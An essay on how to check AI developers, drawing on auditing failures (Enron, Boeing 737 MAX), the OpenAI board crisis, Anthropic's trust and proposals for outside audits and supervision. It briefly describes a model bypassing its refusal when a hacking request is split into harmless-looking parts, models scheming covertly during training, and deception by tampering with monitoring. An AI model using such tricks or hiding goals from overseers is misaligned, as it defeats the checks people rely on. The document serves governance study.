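The collapse of the energy company Enron shows that a large, respected auditor can fail in much the same way as a cheap one in Gujarat. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits, partly through partnerships run by its finance chief. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen employees had permanent offices in Enron's building, and Enron's chief accounting officer had worked for Andersen.

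In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew that its accounting was risky and expected that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. Carl Bass, one of the firm's accounting specialists, objected to several of Enron's methods. After Enron complained about him, Andersen removed him from its work for the company.

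Andersen and the partner in charge of its Enron account had different incentives. Enron provided well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose than to gain by risking its reputation for Enron. But the partner depended heavily on that one client. This principal-agent problem weakens the argument, made by defenders of client-paid audits, that a large firm will protect its reputation because one scandal could drive away all its other clients.

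Prosecutors charged Andersen in March 2002 over the destruction of Enron documents. Clients left, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save it. The penalty fell on the 28,000 Americans who worked for Andersen, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron, which is an extreme example of Bovens's problem of many hands.

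Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a new body to oversee auditors and restricted what else auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues point out that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, supported making companies change auditors regularly. Congress did not require this, and companies still pay their own auditors.

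Boeing's 737 MAX airliner is a different case because the government had the power to stop it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

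A faulty reading from a single sensor could make the MAX's new flight-control system push the plane's nose down. Boeing made the system more powerful during development, and later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training staff about it. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX might have about fifteen more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency had the authority to ground the planes, but it chose to warn pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

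Delegating safety checks to manufacturers has serious defenders. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than outsiders do, and flying became extremely safe during the decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' staff. In 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that the system was sound, though it recommended improvements. Later that year, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over which employees could act for it. People remember Enron and the MAX because they ended in disaster, so we can't use these two cases to estimate how often checkers fail when they depend on the companies they check.

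### Harms that are rare or hard to measure

The field studies varied different parts of a check while leaving others alone.

| Study | What varied | What stayed much the same |
|---|---|---|
| Olken, Java | Chance of an audit | Weak legal penalties |
| Ferraz and Finan, Brazil | Whether the audit came before the election | Auditors and their methods |
| Avis and colleagues, Brazil | Whether a town had already had an audit | Chance of another audit |
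| Bobonis and colleagues, Puerto Rico | Timing of the audit | Audit office |
| Duflo and colleagues, Gujarat | Choice, pay and re-checking of auditors, all together | Regulator's penalties |

No study assigned heavier penalties at random. The evidence on penalties comes from Javanese village heads close to an election, a model of Brazilian mayors, and the dirtiest factories in Gujarat. Each finding could have another explanation, but all three suggest that penalties matter.

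The overseers in these studies could also do something many others cannot, which was to have the harm measured again. An engineer can dig up a road, and a college can take another sample of wastewater ten days after the auditor. But if a hidden fault causes a disaster once in every 10,000 uses of a machine, an inspector who watches 1,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. His report will then look the same as one from an inspector who did no inspection, so his employer cannot reward him for accuracy without waiting for a disaster, which would be too late.

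The employer can still check whether the inspector did the work. Much of the trouble in Gujarat came from auditors who reported measurements they had not taken, and a second team can often discover this without waiting for an accident. But an inspector may do the work honestly and still be using the wrong test.

Where nobody can measure the harm directly, auditors tend to examine paperwork instead. Paperwork can still help indicate theft. In Java, villages whose records auditors scored one standard deviation better had 5.5 percentage points less missing spending, while the auditors' scores for the physical state of the road did not predict theft. But records are easier to improve than conduct, so the connection may weaken once officials know they are judged on their records.

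Another approach is to plant a fault. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. For example, an airline could disconnect a warning light on a parked plane before an inspection. This tests an inspector's diligence even when real faults are very rare, but it only covers faults that someone already knows how to create.

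## Why are AI developers compared with officeholders, and are their internal checks enough?

The head of an AI company who decides whether to release a new model is in much the same position as the town's purchasing officer. The company head has seen the internal test results, while outsiders see only the finished product and what the company chooses to publish about it. A release brings in revenue and helps the company keep up with its competitors. If the model later helps someone break into a hospital's computers, much of the harm falls on patients who never dealt with the company and had no say in the decision.

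Comparing AI developers with officeholders does not depend on executives being worse than other people, any more than Aristotle's case for auditing the notables depended on their being worse. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that private firms are making decisions of constitutional importance behind closed doors. It likens a world that depends on a few companies' models to a benevolent dictatorship, because the systems will outlast their builders' good intentions.

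Andy Hall, an American political scientist, makes a similar complaint about the developer Anthropic in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay that Reason (2026) reposted in January. Anthropic has published a "constitution" that describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. Hall calls the document thoughtful but denies that it is a constitution, since Anthropic "writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow". The text still has some value as a check, because it provides written rules to judge by, which Sparta's ephors mostly lacked. Anyone can compare Claude's behaviour with the text, but only Anthropic can act on the comparison.

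### Who or what holds the power?

Hall wants a check on the company, and *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes one on the AI systems as well. It treats some of these systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and private enterprises. A system counts as an actor if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. Fraud-detection software that freezes a customer's bank account would qualify, but a market would not, because no identifiable body within it makes the decisions. The paper does not claim that AI is conscious or should have the legal status of a person.

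One proposal, called a Madisonian architecture, would spread some powers out and keep others at the centre. Communities could veto the use of an AI system in their area, and a system's authority to make decisions would lapse unless someone renewed it. Central oversight bodies could subpoena evidence and impose sanctions. Companies that deploy AI would have a legal duty to act in the interests of the people it affects, and the law could keep AI out of decisions such as criminal sentencing.

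With the subpoena power, an AI overseer would avoid the trouble that the American audit office had in getting Vice President Cheney's records. The local veto would restrain a frontier developer less, because a town can stop its own police from using a model but cannot affect how the developer trains it or who else buys it.

Madison's design also relies on officials having a personal motive to resist one another, and it is hard to see what would give AI, the fourth actor, such a motive. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list ways each actor can check the others, but some of their entries for AI are abuses of power, such as manipulating prices and undermining governments through misinformation.

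Treating AI as an actor could also make it unclear who should answer for it. The three acknowledge that an AI system cannot explain itself, apologise or promise to reform, and they leave the details of accountability to future work. One of their own examples suggests holding people responsible for the algorithms they choose. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose school-leaving exams it had cancelled. It abandoned those grades four days after publishing them in England, and the head of the exam regulator and the top civil servant in the education department both left their posts that month.

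Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, worries about the small groups who might control powerful AI systems. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she pointed out that anyone who wants to launch a coup or run a company like Amazon needs the cooperation of many other people, who can refuse. If AI systems could do the work instead, a few individuals could carry out plans that almost everyone else found abhorrent.

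For example, suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. Real plotters choose their helpers carefully, so the true figures would differ, but a plot with fewer members would still be easier to keep secret.

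Several of the older checks rested on this power to refuse. According to tradition, Rome's plebeians won their tribunes by refusing to fight, but their refusal would have achieved nothing if the patricians had had an army of machines. Hadshar also doubts that checks that evolved over centuries to work at human speed will keep up with AI. The Supreme Court took less than two months to make Truman return the steel mills, but a company with millions of tireless AI workers might do a great deal in that time.

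Hadshar accepts that she is predicting something far more extreme than any past concentration of power, and says she would not be very concerned about it if AI stopped improving. The main objection is that almost everyone would lose from such an outcome and so would resist it. She replies that people might not notice in time, might be busy with other crises, or might settle for a share of the new wealth. Her reply makes it plausible that resistance would fail, but doesn't show how likely that is. Her remedies include giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists access to the best AI systems, so that the executive branch is not the only part of the state with them.

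Hamilton Mann, a visiting scholar at the Wharton School, applies Montesquieu's argument to software. In *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers*, Mann (2026) asks what happens when one algorithm defines its own rules, carries them out and decides whether the results are acceptable. In *Three Questions for Hamilton Mann, Author of Trias Algorithmica*, he told Bruce Rosenstein that some AI systems already combine these powers, because they shape behavior much as laws do, increasingly act without supervision, and act as judges when people accept their output as the only possible conclusion.

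A hiring program that chooses the criteria, rejects applicants and then measures its own success by how well the people it picked perform will never detect the good candidates it turned away. An employer could separate these functions by letting managers set the criteria and having someone else interview a sample of the rejected applicants. But if the same developer supplies the tools for all three functions, they may be separate in name only, as the branches of government can be when one party controls them all. Separating an algorithm's functions also doesn't restrain decisions that people make themselves, such as when to release a model.

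### Where the comparison breaks down

Executives manage private property rather than hold public office, and the people they use power on behalf of are mainly the company's shareholders. An owner may take risks with his own business that a treasurer may not take with the town's money. The Athenian people's right to choose and remove their officials does not carry over to AI companies, because a jury of citizens has no obvious claim to dismiss the head of a firm it does not own.

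This objection is weaker against the public's right to an audit, because the law has long limited the harm owners may do to others. The pollution audits in Gujarat, for example, covered private factories. Some AI developers have also claimed to act for the public. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the stated aim of benefiting humanity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects.

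Shareholders cannot always remove an executive. Fair Observer's *The End of the Negotiation* (2026) describes how technology founders have kept shares with extra votes since Google's flotation in 2004. At SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, Elon Musk has about 79 per cent of the votes with 40 per cent of the equity, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent. The article is a polemic, but it concedes that a founder with a long-term plan may need protection from impatient investors. That protection also means that the only people who would normally have the right to remove him cannot do so.

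Defenders of AI companies can also point out that dissatisfied customers can cancel a subscription more easily than citizens can leave a country. The risk of losing customers does put pressure on companies, and it reduces the need for public checks on price and quality. But it does little for people who were never customers, such as the patients of the hacked hospital. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that organisations redesign their procedures and retrain their staff around an AI system, which makes leaving harder over time. Competition can also discourage testing, because a company that delays a release for further tests may lose business to one that doesn't. The case for outside measurement is therefore strongest where the harm falls on third parties.

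Another objection is that the state is more dangerous than any company because it has police and an army. According to Fair Observer, David Sacks, who had recently been the White House's adviser on AI, used Juvenal's question about guarding the guards to argue against regulating the industry. The article's response is that Sacks had held just this kind of power himself while keeping his investments in the industry. That is a fair criticism of Sacks, but it does not answer his question. A lecture published by LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, makes a more substantial case for the worry. It argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI will remove those limitations.

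This objection is a good reason not to let one government agency control both the inspection and the use of AI systems. It is a much weaker reason to leave developers unaudited, because a government that wanted to misuse AI could get it from an unaudited company as easily as from an audited one. Hadshar is similarly wary of putting all AI development into a single international institution, and prefers an international body that would buy from several competing developers.

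The strongest objection to the comparison is that an AI disaster might come from an honest mistake. The older designs were mainly meant to stop people from stealing, taking bribes or seizing power, and penalties work better on people who know they are doing wrong than on people who believe they are acting safely. Suppose a release would earn a company 100 and has a 2 per cent chance of causing harm worth 10,000. The expected harm is 200, so the company ought to hold the model back. But if its managers mistakenly think the chance is 0.5 per cent, they will expect harm of only 50 and release the model, even if the law would make the company pay for all of the harm. A penalty would deter them only if it exceeded 20,000, and the company might go bankrupt before it paid that much.

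An independent test that corrected the managers' estimate would stop them without a harsher penalty. So the parts of the older designs that hold up best against this objection are a second opinion from someone with no stake in the release and the need for someone else's consent before the act. Prosecution afterwards is less useful and can do harm, as it may have when Nicias delayed his retreat for fear of an Athenian court. In American aviation, by contrast, pilots have been able to report their own errors to NASA in confidence since 1976, and the regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot has reported.

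Error and self-interest are hard to separate in practice, because managers who would gain from a release may find it easier to believe the lower estimate of its risk. With the 737 MAX, Boeing both deceived the regulator and overestimated how quickly pilots would recognise a failure of the new control system.

### OpenAI's board against its chief executive

An AI company could try to meet these concerns itself by giving someone inside it the power to overrule the people who want to proceed. In 2023, the board of OpenAI's original non-profit had that power. It controlled the business, and its legal duty was to the organisation's mission instead of to investors. Its members were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

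Fan and Nguyen (2025) recount the events day by day in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing the board to bring both men back. On Sunday, the board replaced its first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear.

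On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. Microsoft had assured them all of jobs. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat.

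OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, about the strongest sanction a check can have, but it controlled nothing the company needed to keep running. The ephors were in a similar position, since they could order a king's arrest but did not command his soldiers. Fan and Nguyen explain that in a typical startup, investors sit on the board and often hold most of the votes, so a decision to remove the founder has the support of the people funding the company. OpenAI's investors opposed the board's decision, and its staff could leave to work elsewhere. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

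The directors made matters worse by giving the public none of the particulars that Machiavelli demanded of an accuser. Employees had to decide whether to back a leader they knew without being able to examine the charge against him. Six months later, Toner said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If the directors had published that example at the time, they might have won more support.

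A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, so it would be wrong to describe the dismissal as a board's failed attempt to halt a dangerous model. However, the firm worked for a committee of OpenAI's new board, and the company released only a summary of the findings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the review ended.

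The staff and investors, who depended on the company, could also claim to have acted as a check, because they overruled a board that had chosen its own members and, in practice, answered to almost nobody. Their threat worked because OpenAI could not operate without them. If Hadshar is right about where AI is heading, employees will lose that power, and in a future dispute between a board and a chief executive, whichever of them controls the company's AI systems may win.

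Fan and Nguyen think novel company structures have not solved the problem, and propose a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. A legal duty would help directors justify an unpopular decision and prevent them from quietly abolishing the committee when it became inconvenient. OpenAI has since moved partly in this direction. When it restructured in October 2025, its commitments to Delaware's attorney general included a safety committee with the power to halt a release. The committee has stop authority, at least on paper, and a state official has an interest in whether OpenAI respects it. The committee would still have to learn of the danger in time, then persuade the staff to obey.

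### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, separates the people who choose directors from the people who profit. It does this through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described in September 2023. The trust has up to five trustees, who may not have a financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that carries no right to profits but lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors they could elect was to grow in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

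The trustees do not run the company or approve its models. If they thought a release was too dangerous, they could question the directors they had chosen and replace them if necessary, and a majority of the board could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Because this process is slow, the trust is better suited to changing the company's general direction than to stopping an imminent release. Anthropic also agreed to give the trustees advance notice of major corporate actions, which provides some of the information they need to act as a check.

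The trustees gain nothing from higher profits, so they have less reason than ordinary directors to favour a risky release, but they also lack a rival's motive to look for trouble. Anthropic picked the first trustees, who now choose their own successors in consultation with the company. This protects them from investors, but Carthage's boards of five also filled their own vacancies, and the judges they chose eventually answered to nobody. Short terms reduce this danger for the trust, though trustees who pick one another may still come to share the company's outlook.

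A sufficiently large supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the supermajority required rises as the trust gains power. The company defended this as a safeguard in case an experimental structure went wrong, and it is a sensible precaution against five unaccountable trustees. But shareholders would be most likely to use it when the trustees were blocking something very profitable, which is also when a check on the company would matter most.

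The trust is meant to serve the public, but the public cannot enforce its purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its public purpose against profit, and in a private company they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. Even if the trustees used all their powers, they might face the same opposition from investors, staff and computing suppliers that defeated OpenAI's board. They would be better placed than that board if they had explained their standards in advance and told employees early what was wrong.

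### An auditor on the payroll

Boards and trustees can act only on what they know, and much of that comes from the managers they are supposed to supervise. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes using internal audit to give directors their own source of information. An internal audit function is a permanent team of employees who examine how well the company manages risk and report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee, instead of to the chief executive. Gomez and colleagues also proposed internal audit for AI developers in December 2025.

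Schuett uses the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use, to explain the team's place. In an AI company, the first line would be the teams that build and release models, who remain responsible for the risks. The second line would be the specialists who advise those teams and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which does neither kind of work and so can assess the other two lines without reviewing its own work.

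Suppose a company's policy requires it to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons. Without repeating the test, an internal auditor could check whether the engineers had tested the final version of the model or an earlier one, and whether anyone had relaxed the passing score after seeing the results. With access to the records, she could also quickly catch invented results like those in Gujarat. Schuett adds that the audit team could give whistleblowers someone to talk to. An employee may be more willing to raise a concern with a colleague who reports to the board than to break a confidentiality agreement by telling a journalist.

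Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger financial controls and better fraud prevention. That evidence is encouraging but indirect, since well-run companies may be more likely to hire good auditors, and accounting fraud is easier to define than a dangerous AI capability. He also notes that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on its staff's ability to recognise bad practice. This last limit is a serious problem in AI, where few people understand the tests and most of those who do could earn more by building models.

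An internal auditor can be captured, meaning that she comes to side with the people she examines, as the foremen did with their workers. She eats lunch with those people and may own shares in the company. She has better access than any outsider, but her next promotion may depend on someone she has criticised. Reporting directly to the board reduces this danger only if the board, not the chief executive, decides her pay and whether she keeps her job.

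Such a line helped expose fraud at the telecoms company WorldCom in 2002. Cynthia Cooper, its head of internal audit, found that the company was recording ordinary running costs as investments, which inflated its profits. When the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit, she went to the chairman of the board's audit committee, and the board dismissed Sullivan that June. WorldCom's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed the fraud. Cooper found it too late to save the company, which disclosed $3.8 billion in false entries and went bankrupt within a month.

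Cooper also had a standard that WorldCom's managers could not change. Accounting rules determined which costs counted as investments, and securities law required the company to tell its shareholders the truth. An internal auditor at an AI developer may have little to audit against except the company's own safety policy, which managers can rewrite beforehand if they expect to fail the audit.

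## How do proposals say an outside checker of AI developers should be set up?

Outside checkers do not depend on the company for promotion, and they can judge it by a standard that its managers did not write. But they start with less knowledge than employees, and somebody has to choose them, pay them and decide what happens when they object. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) takes financial auditing as its main model, while *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) starts from bank supervision.

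A hard case helps to compare these proposals. Suppose an auditor is testing a new model a week before its release. The model refuses to help anyone break into a hospital's computers, but she finds that it will if the user splits the job into several harmless-looking requests. The company has already announced the release date, and a proper fix would take a month.

### What should an auditor examine?

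Brundage and colleagues want private experts with access to confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security. These auditors would also compare the developer's conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Like internal auditors, they would often have only the company's own policy as a standard, because existing regulations mostly require a developer to have a safety policy and seldom specify what it must contain.

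The plan covers the whole company because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. A developer may guard its public chatbot well while its staff use a more powerful version with fewer restrictions. A model that passes its tests may become more dangerous a week later, when the company connects it to a new tool. Someone who steals a model can run it without the safeguards the auditor approved.

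Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, so that readers of an audit report know how far they can rely on it.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, some internal documents | Standard tests found no sign of a particular danger | Abilities that take expert effort to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
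| 2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the systems' internals, decision records, staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and the right to examine any decision | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
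| 4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, checks on the hardware, surprise inspections | The company is keeping to an agreed restriction, even if it wants to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the leading ones. They estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels, but they call these figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

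At the two lower levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her, so these audits are better suited to finding honest mistakes than fraud. But a level 1 auditor could easily miss the hospital flaw, because she would find it only if she thought to split up the request. The levels measure access and effort, and nobody has yet shown how many more faults an auditor finds at level 2 than at level 1.

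Other evaluators want to start earlier. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a research digest, summarises a July 2026 proposal from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo argues that signs of scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, may appear halfway through training and disappear before anyone tests the finished model. It wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions, the training data, and the record of how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo expects this work to run alongside training without delaying release. An auditor who began months earlier would also be less likely to discover a serious flaw only a week before release.

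### Keeping secrets on both sides

Developers have good reasons to be wary of giving auditors deep access. A rival or a hostile government would pay a great deal for a copy of a leading model, and an auditor who works for several companies might carry ideas from one to another. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to answer them correctly.

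Brundage and colleagues suggest some old remedies: background checks, secured computers on the company's premises, and dividing sensitive information among several auditors so that none sees all of it. They also think the auditor should, like a financial auditor, draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

In August 2026 AVERI, an auditing research institute that Brundage leads, reported a technical solution it called a double-blind evaluation. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on unused questions from a private set of safety tests. According to MINT, Google and AVERI first agreed on the code that would run inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Google then loaded its encrypted model into the enclave, and AVERI loaded its encrypted questions. Google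 never saw the questions, AVERI never held the model, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because some of Google's code was too complicated to prepare for inspection and Google's own services verified that the enclave was running the agreed software. The model was also small enough to fit on a single chip, unlike the largest models. The organisers estimated the extra computing cost at below 5 per cent and found that legal agreements and code review were the main expense.

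The experiment is good evidence that a developer can let outsiders test a small commercial model without either side revealing its secrets. This kind of testing would not help an auditor find out whether a manager had ignored a warning, because that requires reading documents and interviewing people.

### Who should choose the checker?

Governments divide auditing between public and private bodies differently in different industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit systems, mostly American, in areas such as nuclear cybersecurity, aircraft, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the possible harm was severe and uncertain, where claims were expensive to verify, and where auditors handled sensitive information. Private auditors did more where many companies needed auditing and the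 tests were routine.

Stein and colleagues apply this pattern to AI. They want public bodies, or experts those bodies appoint, to run the safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could examine a company's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only the model's answers. The public testers would probably handle the hospital flaw, because a detailed account of it would be useful to criminals.

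Their comparison shows who audits each industry but not how well the audits work. Aviation is one of their examples of strong public involvement, yet the American regulator left much of the work of checking the 737 MAX to Boeing's employees. Formal public responsibility for audits is therefore weak evidence that the testing is independent.

The main obstacle is finding enough staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need hundreds of people for AI audits. Brundage and colleagues think the specialised non-profits and government institutes that assess frontier AI probably employ only a few hundred people in total, so one national agency could need about as many people as now work in the entire field.

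The shortage of experts is the best argument for private auditors, who can pay more and hire faster than a government can. Brundage and colleagues also propose training academics and letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical jobs. The lead auditor could not own shares in the company being audited. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in a large private market, but the shortage is real regardless.

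A regulatory market is a compromise between public and private control. Developers would buy oversight from private supervisors, which governments would license and supervise. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that a United Nations scientific panel on AI lists regulatory markets among the options. In one version, the government sets an acceptable level of risk and private bodies find the cheapest way to stay below it, so officials would not need to master every new test. But developers would still choose their supervisors, so the government would have to stop supervisors from competing to be the most lenient.

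### Who should pay?

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from the trial in Gujarat, where auditors reported pollution far more truthfully once factories stopped doing both. Brundage and colleagues also regard payment by the audited company as risky. They list insurers, business customers and an industry levy as other possible sources of funding, but do not choose among them.

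*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund. Each leading company would contribute an estimated $10 million to $50 million, or about 0.05 per cent of what it invests in general-purpose AI. The fund would select and pay the assessors and move them to a different company after a set period. An independent non-profit would run it, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool money. By the cost estimates for the assurance levels, even a $10 million contribution would pay for about ten level 2 audits, so finding enough auditors may be harder than paying them.

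With a pooled fund, no auditor has to please a particular client, but companies still share an interest in lenient audits. If contributions are voluntary, companies that dislike the results can all give less, which a compulsory levy would prevent. There is also no evidence from Gujarat that central payment works by itself.

Brundage has also raised a simpler rule in which companies pay for their audits but cannot choose the auditor. AVERI took no payment for the Gemini test and refuses money from frontier developers, although it accepts free use of their models.

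### What should the public learn?

If everything about the hospital flaw were published, attackers would learn how to use it, but if the company kept it all secret, hospitals and everyone else would have to rely on the company's word.

Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary of what the auditor examined, the assurance level, and her conclusions. The company could write this summary, but the auditor would have to certify that it was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about what to leave out. In this case, the summary could state that the safeguards had a serious weakness and give the date it was repaired, without describing the trick.

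Rosenbacke and colleagues want the public to learn about decisions as well as tests. Before any important step, such as a release, the company would record the evidence, any objections and the name of the person who decided. The public would see who decided and whether anyone had objected. Only the supervisor would learn who had objected, so that junior employees could object safely. Naming the manager responsible would provide some accountability that test scores don't, though managers who fear exposure may choose whatever is easiest to defend.

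The Gemini test shows that giving an outside checker private access can still leave the public knowing little. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score.

### Why Rosenbacke and colleagues want more than an embedded evaluator

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the promise but argue that it leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank that dislikes a supervisor's findings cannot stop her pay. She can ask a question, then issue a warning, then give an order, and both sides know these steps in advance. If the bank still does nothing, she can freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise more capital. An evaluator who can only work inside the company and publish findings has none of these powers.

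They propose a supervisory team inside each developer, which a pooled fund would pay. Concerns would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body outside the company, with a time limit at each step. A person who did not report to the chief executive would hold stop authority over a short published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
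- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting AI agents, which are systems that act on their own, operate outside a closed test environment

Developers could begin by signing a contract, without waiting for a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that New York's banks did something similar before the United States had a central bank. The banks examined one another through the clearing house that settled payments between them, and it could suspend or expel a member that failed. But a company that faces an expensive stop may leave the contract or move the work abroad. A company that is alone in accepting stops may also lose ground to its rivals, so the stops would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting supervision will need a law.

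Bank supervision is one example of what a legal version might look like. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank groups. Peter Wills considers when governments should use this approach in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). He defines regulatory supervision by the power to gather information and wide discretion over how to use it. He would allow it only where no other kind of regulation could achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could succeed. He argues that supervising frontier AI developers meets this test, and suggests that supervisors should be able to delay or prohibit a model's deployment, order changes to it, or undo a deployment.

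Giving officials discretion over what to ask helps answer the objection that audits turn into box-ticking, because a company can prepare more easily for a fixed list of questions than for an official who may ask anything. The burden is manageable because there are only a few frontier developers. Officials can also abuse such discretion, as Sparta's ephors did.

### The supervisor at Credit Suisse

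The Swiss bank Credit Suisse is a difficult case for anyone who wants to model AI oversight on bank supervision. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its powers. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews and recorded 382 points requiring action. It never used its strongest power, withdrawing the bank's licence. In March 2023, as customers were pulling out their money, the authorities arranged a sale to its rival UBS over a weekend.

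Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that supervisors must use their powers as well as hold them. They are right, but FINMA's strongest power may also have been too destructive to use. Suppose a supervisor sees a 10 per cent chance of a bank failure that would cost the country 1,000. Closing the bank would certainly cost 300, because the closure itself would cause panic. The expected loss from waiting is only 100, so she waits, and she may reach the same conclusion every year until the bank fails. An order that cost 20 and removed the danger would be worth giving once the chance of failure passed 2 per cent.

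FINMA could not even impose fines, and after the collapse it asked for stronger powers. An AI supervisor would likewise need measures between a warning and shutting down the company. For example, it could hold back one model for a month, which would do far less damage than closing a bank. An official will still see the delay as damaging if the company is about to sell shares or a foreign rival is about to release something similar.

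### Time to build and time to check

A supervisor also needs enough time to understand what she is asked to approve. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish two figures for every new generation of its systems. The first is the time from the start of training until the system is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents the team fixed in advance.

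Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and one team needs six months to review each model. After two years, the company will have built six models and the team will have reviewed three. A second team would prevent the backlog, but each review would still end two months after the company had replaced the model under review.

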